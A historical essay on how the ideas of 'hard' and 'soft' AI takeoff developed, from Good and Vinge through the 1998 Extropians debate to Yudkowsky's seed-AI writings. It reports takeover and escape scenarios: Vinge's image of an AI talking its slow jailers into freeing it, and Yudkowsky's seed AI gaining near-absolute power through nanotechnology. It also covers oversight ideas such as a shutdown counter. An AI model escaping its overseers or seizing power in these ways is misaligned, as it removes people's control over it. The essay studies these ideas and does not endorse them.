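# The origins of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff": I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, the SL4 mailing list and Creating Friendly AI

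## Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity, 1965 to 1993

"Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" mean a fast and a slow transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far above it. Writers disagree about how fast a takeoff must be to count as hard. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, put it at perhaps under 100 hours, while the LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* entry allows minutes, days or months. The idea is older than the terms, which appear in neither of the two texts where it took shape, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by Vinge.

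### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave most of his pages to the brain: how groups of neurons might store meanings, and how an artificial neural network might do the same. The argument that made the paper famous fills one paragraph near the start. In steps, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
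2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow ("unquestionably", in Good's view), and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

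Good's argument depends mostly on his definition. A machine that beats every human at every kind of thinking would also beat every human engineer at engineering. Human engineers built this machine, so it should be able to build a better one. Good did not spell out that last inference, and he did not argue that the process would continue. For it to continue, the second machine must be enough of an improvement to design a third, and so on. Ever smaller gains would satisfy step 3 without producing an explosion.

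The proviso in step 5 is odd because Good hoped the machine would tell people how to control it and did not ask them to work that out themselves.

Good's five steps describe a feedback loop, in which better machines are better at designing machines, but they don't specify its speed. If the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits inside two years. If every generation takes a year, a hundred generations take a century, with no single week of dramatic change. If improvements get harder to find, so that each generation takes twice as long as the last, ten generations take 1,023 years. Few people would call the third case an explosion, but all three fit what Good wrote.

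### Good on pace, cost and dates

Elsewhere in the paper Good made several remarks that bear on speed, and they don't all point the same way.

Two of Good's remarks suggest that the stretch just above human level is short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also thought that a baby's ability to get to know the world is more remarkable than anything the child learns afterwards, but not much more remarkable than what lower animals achieve. If so, most of the difficulty lies in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

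In a third remark with similar implications, this one about hardware, Good guessed that a well-designed machine of about a billion components might be as capable of learning its way to ultraintelligence as a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many. Good did not make the connection, but if he was right, a machine that designs machines would have a lot of room to make gains from design alone.

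Good also expected, however, that the first machine would need to be taught like a child, by reward and punishment. Until it existed, he thought, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and computers working very closely together, and he expected the achievements of such partnerships by about 1980 to attract large grants. He also considered a science-fiction machine that refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could "gradually" improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. "Gradually" is the only adverb he used for the pace of this self-improvement, an early sketch of the idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky built into his "seed AI" after 2000.

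Good had been more direct six years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), a research lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. The 1965 paper cites it right beside the phrase "intelligence explosion". In the lecture, he supposed that a good enough machine, costing say $100 million, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass from lacking even one very good machine to owning large numbers of superb ones after "only a very short transition period".

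Good's "very short transition" is the closest he came to the later idea of a hard takeoff. He based it on a threshold rather than on machines rapidly redesigning themselves. He thought a machine below the critical size would not be worth having, so people would have no series of partly capable machines to practise on. He also thought people could partly choose the speed. He argued that research on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not repeat the "very short transition" in 1965, when he wrote with more urgency and opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

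The obstacle Good discussed most was money. He estimated that simulating a whole brain and body might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would put up more than £100 million, a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth.

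In the 1959 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (about 13 to 30 years), if it came within the next hundred years at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he allowed more time, saying it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In both forecasts he estimated when the explosion would start, but not how long it would last.

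The paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. It came out in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, which carries a 1965 copyright, though some people cite it as Good (1966). Neither the paper nor the lecture uses the word "takeoff".

### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it his first attempt at the subject in print. At that stage he stressed how opaque the future would become, and compared it to the centre of a black hole.

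Vinge set out the idea in full ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium on March 30 and 31, 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this event the Singularity, the point at which our old models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules".

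Vinge looked for precursors and found one in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge treated this as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, but Ulam described only what the conversation "centered on" and did not say which of them put it that way. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely get a glut of technical riches.

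Good had written about a machine. Vinge allowed for four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and smarter than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

Since the first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, Vinge was willing to give dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with his annotations from 2003, in which he kept that window. He was not certain the event would come at all. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people supposed. If so, the computers of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short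 of a brain, and hardware progress might stall before closing the gap.

Vinge quoted Good's argument, including its proviso, and thought it captured "the essence of the runaway", but complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He supported this point, which bears directly on step 5, with a thought experiment. If you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would help much, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the unrestricted versions.

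This criticism is fair to that one paragraph but less fair to Good's work as a whole. In his 1959 lecture, Good said the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and in 1965 he raised the possibility that people would become redundant. Vinge reread the 1965 paper for his 2003 annotations and called it more insightful than the passage he had quoted.

### How fast Vinge thought it would go

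Vinge added a claim about speed to Good's loop. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid, and he saw no reason why it would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The intervals between successive entities would then shrink, as in the first of the three cases above.

Vinge supports this claim with an analogy. Natural selection tests variations by trying them out in the world, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run those simulations at much higher speeds, he argues, should outpace us by a similar margin. The analogy gives a reason to expect a large speed-up but no way to calculate its size. Faster thought also would not necessarily make each new mind easier to design than the last.

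The essay's timescales are correspondingly loose, ranging from an eye-blink to a couple of months. Vinge wrote that the change might throw away all the old rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and that developments people had thought a million years off would likely happen in the next century. He mentioned Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes take hours. He said the Singularity would probably arrive faster than any technical revolution so far, then asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He answered that he had only analogies to offer, mainly the rise of humankind. Only the 2005 to 2030 window reads like a forecast he would stand behind, and that window is for the start of the change.

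Vinge was more definite that the trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He also expected the software to be tricky and to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The first such machine would then have spare computing power from the start, which would help explain a sudden jump, though Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself.

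Vinge expected the approach to the Singularity, by contrast, to be long and visible. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs. Radical ideas that once took decades to enter the culture already seemed to take about eighteen months. The Singularity would loom larger until everyone took the notion for granted, but its arrival might still be a great surprise.

Vinge also considered intelligence amplification (IA), which means reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people through computers, networks or biology rather than building a separate mind. He thought it very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and building up from ourselves ought to be easier than first working out what we are and then reproducing all of it in machines. He saw every improvement in how people get and share information as a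 small step in IA, though its developers usually did not recognise it as one. In his view, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of the projects he suggested, he singled out the internet as the one that might bring on the Singularity first.

Vinge wrote that if networks spread widely enough, it might seem as if all our artifacts "had suddenly wakened", so even intelligence amplification (IA), which comes in increments and keeps people involved, could end in an abrupt change. He had hoped IA would be the safer road, but was unconvinced because enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", with millions of years of evolved competitiveness behind them. He discussed both the easy road and the fast transition in the essay, but never presented them as two separate scenarios.

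In 1998, Vinge named a hard and a soft takeoff as separate possibilities in *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians mailing list. His 1993 essay describes a fast transition but never uses the word "takeoff". Readers of the 2013 reprint could easily think it does, because the 2003 annotations define both terms in the middle of the original argument and make "Blood Music" the example of a hard takeoff.

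## Vinge names hard and soft takeoff, 1998

Vinge argued in 1993 that each new mind would take less time to create than the last, but he put no numbers on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied some in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Computing speed was doubling about every two years. Suppose that programs as intelligent as people take over the research, and run on the computers they are improving. A doubling still costs them two years of work as they experience it (two "subjective" years). After the first doubling, though, they think twice as fast, so the second takes one calendar year, the third six months, and so on:

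2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

At the end of the fourth year the formula gives infinite speed.

The answer depends on the length of the first interval and on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Under that assumption, the total is twice the first interval. If each doubling instead takes *g* times as much work as the one before, each calendar interval is *g*/2 times the previous one. A first interval of *T* then gives a total of *T*/(1 − *g*/2), as long as *g* is below 2. When *g* is 2, the intervals stop shrinking and there is no runaway.

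| First doubling | Work for each later doubling (*g*) | Calendar intervals | Time to infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | the same (1) | 2, 1, 0.5 ... years | 4 years |
| 2 months | the same (1) | 2, 1, 0.5 ... months | 4 months |
| 2 years | half as much again (1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.125 ... years | 8 years |
| 2 years | twice as much (2) | 2, 2, 2 ... years | never; ten doublings take 20 years |

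In November 1996 Yudkowsky posted a short version of the argument to the Extropians list, an email list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. "Computer power does not equal smartness," the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. In the same thread Leitl (1996) denied that computers were doubling every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that chip-making would soon reach its limits, after which everyone would have to wait for nanotechnology. In 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not a plausible scenario because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

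### Hanson's colloquium

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so in 1998 he organised a discussion of a single version, Vinge's. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Those four wrote nothing, but thirteen others did, among them Yudkowsky, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, and Hanson himself. Vinge answered them in writing, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

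Hanson's own comment disputed the claim that smarter minds make still smarter ones faster. He wrote that people who believe this tend to picture an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, and to assume that the next 1% will be no harder. He expected it to be harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Factory workers, for example, get more productive with practice, but at a slowing rate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, because the chips had become harder to design (last row of the table). He also argued that a one-off gain in thinking speed makes some kinds of production cheaper, which gives the economy a one-off jump rather than permanently faster growth.

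Vinge still based his case for a fast transition on his 1993 analogy with natural selection. On September 7, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He thought history contradicted this, because growth had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, then hardly accelerated over a century in which computers became vastly faster.

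Hal Finney, a regular on the list, replied the same day that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking to matter yet. Once their total power was thousands and then millions of times humanity's, problem-solving might grow to match. Hanson answered that, even if so, computing power growing at its current rate would give a doubling every two years or so, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Finney had a fair answer to the historical evidence, but he gave no reason to think improvements would stay easy to find, and Hanson's case rests mostly on their getting harder to find.

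Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, did try to give one. He was answering More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superintelligence, since human-level researchers already existed and had not built anything smarter than themselves. Yudkowsky described a loop between an AI's intelligence and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. A smarter AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it smarter again. The process stalls if each gain yields a smaller one, and runs away if each yields an equal or larger one.

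Yudkowsky expected an AI to stall until it understood its own architecture, because until then it could only tune its existing abilities, not design new ones. He predicted that this bottleneck would be followed by "a sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and quickly pass it. He was already calling such a system a "seed AI". He admitted that Max More could be right and that an AI might get stuck at human level, though for ten years at most. On the list he guessed that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman technical ability.

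### Vinge's three futures

Vinge joined the discussion with a post that he wrote on September 15 and Hanson forwarded to the list the next day. "For planning purposes", Vinge divided the future into three possibilities:

- the Singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it;
- a hard takeoff;
- a soft takeoff.

Vinge did not define the two takeoffs or say how long either would last. He had come closer to a definition in his written replies to the colloquium, where he used "soft takeoff" as another name for a slow transition. He thought a slow transition would be much safer and hoped for one, but expected the actual transition to be "superfast".

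He then ranked specific scenarios from most to least likely, while remarking that it was foolish to bet:

1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution";
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
3. intelligence amplification (IA), tied with "Metaman".

Vinge's replies help explain the second item. In them he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never come, citing a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under such a law each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold improvement (about ten doublings) adds only ten times that amount. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He would bet on failure if people went on building large systems by deterministic engineering, but he thought the Singularity was probably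 on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods.

This preference for biological methods fits his first choice. He doesn't explain "fine-grained distribution" in the post, except to remark that the "evolutionary path" of such systems had impressed him. In computing, the phrase suggests work split into small pieces across many processors. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) had imagined something like it, a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Its minds have no fixed boundaries. A large one can form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. His model was bacteria, which swap genes so freely that the boundaries between species are hard to draw.

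"Metaman" comes from Gregory Stock's 1993 book of that name, which describes humanity and its machines as a single global organism. Vinge expected this version to have "a very 'gentle' take off". It might be hard to notice. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought it had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commenters, argued similarly on the list that companies already design things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747, so by that standard superhuman intelligence had already arrived.

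In 1998 Vinge used "hard takeoff" to describe the speed of the change, whatever caused it. It did not require a single self-improving machine, and he thought the most likely version would be spread over a vast number of machines. He gave AI a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff and thought IA might develop slowly at first and then explosively. His later example, "Blood Music", is about intelligent cells, not computers. He did not explain why a distributed system should take off so fast when Metaman, which is also distributed, would be gentle. One possible reason, which Vinge did not give, is that people remain working parts of Metaman and would hold it to something like human speed.

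This exasperated Hanson, who had hoped for a definite, testable claim. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Hanson wrote that Vinge's views on speed were dramatic but were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them. That seems a bit harsh, since Vinge had offered his analogy with natural selection, though he never answered the economic objections to it in any detail.

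### Yudkowsky's "takeoff time"

Three days before Vinge's post, Yudkowsky used the word "takeoff" on the list in a similar way. Finney had pointed out that the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from people linking their minds, not from AI. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that intelligence enhancement makes for good stories because it has "a relatively long takeoff time".

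His reason was that enhancement works in a two-stage cycle. Smarter people have to invent better technology, which then has to make people smarter. An AI that improves itself does both in one step. The human cycle is also slow. Yudkowsky had written about enhancing people by brain surgery, and he thought the methods would need years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective, so the next round couldn't start until a child had grown up. He expected the real Singularity to come from AI, with perhaps a few enhanced people writing the last lines of code.

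Here "takeoff" has a length that depends on the route. Yudkowsky did not call either route hard or soft. In his own post, Vinge wrote of IA, "I agree this might be slow in developing", but didn't say whom he agreed with.

### Who used the terms first

Vinge's replies to the colloquium contain both terms and predate his post, which is often the easiest early source to find. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, told the list on September 2 that the replies were online. In one of them, Vinge called a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence wins for good, spying on each other until the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks.

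"Soft take-off" is a little older still. It appears in Hanson's comment, which was already online when Hanson (1998) advertised the event on August 17 in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Hanson put the term and a duration of "about a century" in quotation marks, in a passage made up largely of Vinge's own phrases, so Vinge had probably used the term before. He may have used it in a 1997 interview with Max and Natasha More, but that is a guess.

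Earlier texts by Vinge lack both terms. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview by Kelly (1995), he said only that once machines matched us, machines smarter than any human would come "soon thereafter", and his 1996 essay on evolution doesn't discuss the speed of the transition. The earliest known uses of the pair therefore date from the late summer of 1998, though an older one may yet turn up. These uses are Vinge's and predate both Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list and his *Creating Friendly AI*, whose 2001 glossary defines a hard takeoff, so Yudkowsky did not coin the pair. He very likely met the terms in the colloquium, since he wrote one of the comments that Vinge was answering.

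### Vinge's definitions of 2005

Vinge attached durations to both terms at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005. In a soft takeoff, the complete transition takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended (Vinge, 2005). He gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Moravec as examples of writers who expected one. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". His 1998 usage did not include that last condition, which makes lack of warning part of the definition along with speed.

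Under these definitions, a transition of three weeks or six months is neither hard nor soft. The classification also depends on when one starts counting, as Yudkowsky's doubling example shows. Counted from the first human-level programs, that transition takes four years, which makes it soft. But after eight doublings, when the programs think 256 times faster than at the start, the remaining doublings take only about 137 hours in total. Counted from that point, the transition is very close to a hard takeoff, though it would still fail Vinge's second condition because the programs' earlier progress would have been an obvious precursor.

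Vinge cared about the distinction because he was hopeful about a soft takeoff and found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He thought it might start with an innocent experiment, a marketing coup or, as in his 1998 reply, a military arms race. He believed banning research would be futile and suggested putting more effort into intelligence amplification (IA), done in public and shared as widely as possible. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but it could let people keep up with events and retain some control over them.

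## Seed AI and hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's writings, 2001 to 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as taking days or hours in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), four years before Vinge gave it "perhaps less than 100 hours". The near-book-length work is about how to build an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky worked for, released it on June 15, 2001. He thought the change could be so quick because of the kind of machine he wanted to build.

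### Seed AI

Yudkowsky said he had invented the term "seed AI". In a mailing-list message from about 1999, he described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall design. Such an AI would make itself more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeat this until it either ran out of hardware or could create "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology. With nanotechnology, it could presumably build itself more hardware and continue improving.

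In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) added that a seed AI would start out less intelligent than a human. He wanted one by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology might otherwise come first. He stressed that these were deadlines, not the most likely dates.

In May 2001 Yudkowsky split his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in two. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI) covered how to build the mind, and *Creating Friendly AI* covered its goals. The second relies on the first, and its glossary entries for "seed AI" and "hard takeoff" both refer the reader to GISAI's opening chapter. The project was at a very early stage. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to the SL4 list that August, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the first goal was to get the parts to work in isolation, and the second was to get them to produce one thought that the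 programmers had choreographed in advance.

He explained self-improvement more fully in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI; Yudkowsky, 2002). It appeared in print five years later in a volume edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (Yudkowsky, 2007).

In LOGI, Yudkowsky separates whatever does the improving from whatever gets improved. Evolution produced human ancestors at an accelerating pace, and human culture has grown exponentially because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge. But evolution itself did not get any smarter, and human brains have stayed essentially the same while culture took off. He calls such processes "weakly self-improving". A seed AI would be "strongly self-improving", because its improvements would go into the thing that makes the improvements. The steps are these:

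1. Programmers build an AI with some general intelligence and some understanding of its own code.
2. The AI improves one of its components, and so becomes part of the cause of that component.
3. The AI gets smarter, through its own work or the programmers'.
4. It returns to the component and improves it again.
5. If this makes it smart enough to find a further round of improvements, and the same holds for every round after that, it no longer needs the programmers.

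Yudkowsky did not think step 5 followed automatically. He compared it to a ladder, where you must see enough from one rung to reach the next, and to a row of dominoes, where the spacing matters more than the size of the first one. He had no evidence about how far apart successive improvements would be, and LOGI does not rule out Hanson's view that improvements get harder to find.

He was also cautious about the early stages, when he expected the programmers to do nearly all the work. He divided self-improvement into four "epochs":

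| Epoch | What the AI can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply fixed routines, like a compiler that speeds up a program without redesigning it | It stops when the routines have nothing left to change |
| 2 | Search for improvements | Each further gain costs exponentially more computing power |
| 3 | See many possible improvements, perhaps all minor | Only the programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds |
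| 4 | Sometimes make itself smarter and so see new kinds of improvement | It may still run out of them without human help |

The list stops just before open-ended self-improvement, which Yudkowsky discussed a few pages later. He said most AI researchers treated the subject as taboo.

He also listed ten advantages that a mind with access to its own code might have over people. One was a sense for code, comparable to human vision. He thought human programmers were like painters with no visual cortex, working one pixel at a time, so an AI with such a sense might beat them at programming before it matched them at anything else. Another was speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while chips perform billions of steps. Several AIs could also pool their hardware into one mind. Yudkowsky thought this mattered because one human has a far greater advantage over six chimpanzees than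 six humans have over one human.

Hardware was a further advantage. Relative to other primates, the prefrontal cortex of human ancestors grew about sixfold over five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years, and a project with an impressive result might raise the money to buy hundreds of times more computing power immediately. The list also included better introspection, freedom from evolved drives such as boredom, and designs that evolution could never reach because they need several changes at once.

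These are good reasons to expect a capable AI to outdo its programmers eventually. They are weaker evidence of runaway improvement, because only the tenth item on the list, self-improvement, is a feedback loop.

### The definition, part by part

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" in the glossary and in a table near the start, which pairs it with a "slow takeoff". The two uses are not quite consistent.

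| | Starts from | Ends at | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff (glossary) | prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence | strong transhumanity or superintelligence | days or hours |
| Hard takeoff (table) | not given | superintelligence | weeks or hours |
| Slow takeoff (table) | not given | transhumanity | months or years |

The glossary's starting level, "prehuman", covers everything from an infantlike or single-purpose program to a fairly mature AI that is still well below human level. In a neighbouring row of the table, the cautious assumption is that a self-modifying system could begin an open-ended climb without general intelligence.

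The end point is not entirely clear. Strong transhumanity means a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee, but the glossary describes "strong superintelligence" in almost the same way. "Weak superintelligence" is human thought at enormously higher speed. Yudkowsky surely didn't intend this, but read literally, the definitions imply that an AI of human ability would complete a hard takeoff if someone moved it to vastly faster hardware within a day, even if it never improved its own design.

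The definition refers to "a mind" and doesn't mention computers or self-improvement. Like Vinge's 1998 usage, it therefore describes the speed of the change and not its cause. It also doesn't require the takeoff to come without warning, a condition Vinge included in his 2005 definition.

A two-week transition counts as hard in the table but not in the glossary. Yudkowsky didn't explain the difference, but "days or hours" is probably the better guide to what he meant, because the glossary entry is a full definition and the table is a shorthand list of opposites. The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff", and the table lists "slow" as the opposite of hard.

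The two rows of the table also cover different increases in capacity, so the gap between hard and slow takeoff is wider than the durations alone suggest. Yudkowsky passes on a suggestion that "transhuman" should mean three or four times human capacity, and "superintelligence" a hundred or a thousand times. From human level, the first is about two doublings away and the second seven to ten. At a steady rate of doubling, a hard takeoff lasting one week would pass the transhuman mark within about two days.

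### A cautious assumption and a forecast

The table lists "conservative" assumptions, and Yudkowsky explained that the word means opposite things to a forecaster and an engineer. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes a slow takeoff, while a cautious designer of Friendly AI assumes a hard one. An AI that stays friendly through a hard takeoff should also stay friendly through a slow one, but the reverse may not hold.

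This doesn't require a hard takeoff to be likely. Yudkowsky compared an AI able to affect billions of lives with one that runs a traffic system and is responsible for a few million lives. He wrote that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the first should weigh as much as the certainty of the second. (A thousandth of six billion is six million.) He didn't accept that arithmetic as an exact rule, but he thought the stakes should count as well as the odds.

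A few pages later he made the separate and much stronger claim that an "ultrarapid takeoff" was "actually the most likely scenario", as well as the cautious one to assume. He expected that, by default, a single seed AI would become superintelligent, develop nanotechnology as fast as physically possible, and gain the potential for nearly absolute power over the world. He left open how much of that power a Friendly AI would choose to use.

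Yudkowsky's forecast and his worst case differed on the number of AIs. He forecast one, but in a second table of assumptions he classed a single AI as the incautious assumption and told designers to plan for many AIs with different goals, any one of which might do severe damage. His forecast was therefore not simply his worst case restated.

The case for caution requires only a small chance of a hard takeoff and very high stakes. The forecast requires three further things: self-improvement must be extremely fast, one AI must get well ahead of any rival, and its intelligence must turn quickly into physical power. Yudkowsky supports the first mostly by citing "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement" and referring readers to GISAI. He presents the second as a consequence of the first, which is reasonable if self-improvement takes hours, because a rival project a month behind would be far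 too late.

For the third, he sketched a scenario in which an AI that had solved protein folding designed molecular machines and ordered the DNA and proteins for them from commercial laboratories. Even if that worked, the AI would have to wait for the laboratories, so its power would lag behind its intelligence. He added that a mind beyond the human level might not need such technology. That may be true, but it is an assertion about abilities that he himself said people cannot predict.

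### The takeoff threshold

Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would become possible at a threshold, which he compared to the critical mass of an atomic bomb. He thought the threshold depended on the system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much the programmers had taught it about being friendly, so a system might cross the threshold before the programmers were ready.

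Computers improve whether or not AI research does, so the longer researchers take, the more computing power the first AI will have. If more computing power can make up for less skill, a delay means that a clumsier and less intelligent system will be able to take off. Its takeoff will also be faster and carry it further beyond human level.

Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a system takes off when its computing power multiplied by its skill reaches some fixed value, and that power doubles every 18 months. After a ten-year delay, the system has about a hundred times the power, so it needs only about a hundredth of the skill to take off. Calculations that would have taken four days take about an hour.

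Yudkowsky thus drew a conclusion about speed that Vinge had not, although Vinge also expected software to lag behind hardware. But he assumed that the threshold exists and that computing power can replace skill even in quite primitive systems. LOGI gives some reason to doubt the latter, since extra computing power helps very little in the second of its epochs. Power may replace skill only in a system that already understands a good deal of its own code. And if weaker AIs had been using the better hardware in the meantime, people would see a series of intermediate systems before any takeoff.

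### Eurisko and the improvements counter

Yudkowsky's example of a possible takeoff from a very low level was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as code. Some of the rules modified other rules, including the ones doing the modifying. Many of the new rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and kept running. He called it the first truly self-enhancing AI, though it had no general intelligence.

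Yudkowsky argued that Lenat took a real but tiny risk when he first switched Eurisko on. Nobody had run a system of that kind before, and nothing in its design could have guided a takeoff if one had begun. Yudkowsky wrote, "The sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff."

He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He gave the alleged odds as three in a million, which was enough for Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to do the calculations in a 1946 report. As far as he knew, nobody had ever considered Eurisko a risk, and he found that disturbing.

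He had a point about the lack of care, but the comparison is less useful for judging how large the risk was. The physicists had equations they could use to work out whether a reaction in the air would sustain itself. Yudkowsky had no such equations for self-improvement, and Eurisko's failure to take off was evidence about that program but did not show where the threshold lies.

His practical answer was "controlled ascent", in which an AI that might be taking off slows down so that its programmers can catch up. For primitive systems he proposed an "improvements counter" that adds one for every new rule, better rule, adjusted parameter or discovery. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day but makes 50,000 within 24 hours should alert its programmers, save its state and shut down. It should check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine might improve a great deal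 in an hour.

He then suggested a gentler version, which counts improvements since a programmer last approved the program's progress:

- at 10,000, it sends the programmers an early alert;
- at 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls them in;
- at 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

The margin of 1,000 allows for learning that happens automatically after the program has stopped trying to improve. At the normal rate, programmers who leave for two weeks come back to a count of 14,000, which is enough to trigger an alert but not a stop. If the daily number instead doubled every day from the start of their holiday, the count would reach 31,000 after five days and pass 50,000 on the sixth. At the sixth day's rate, the last 1,000 improvements before shutdown would take about 45 minutes.

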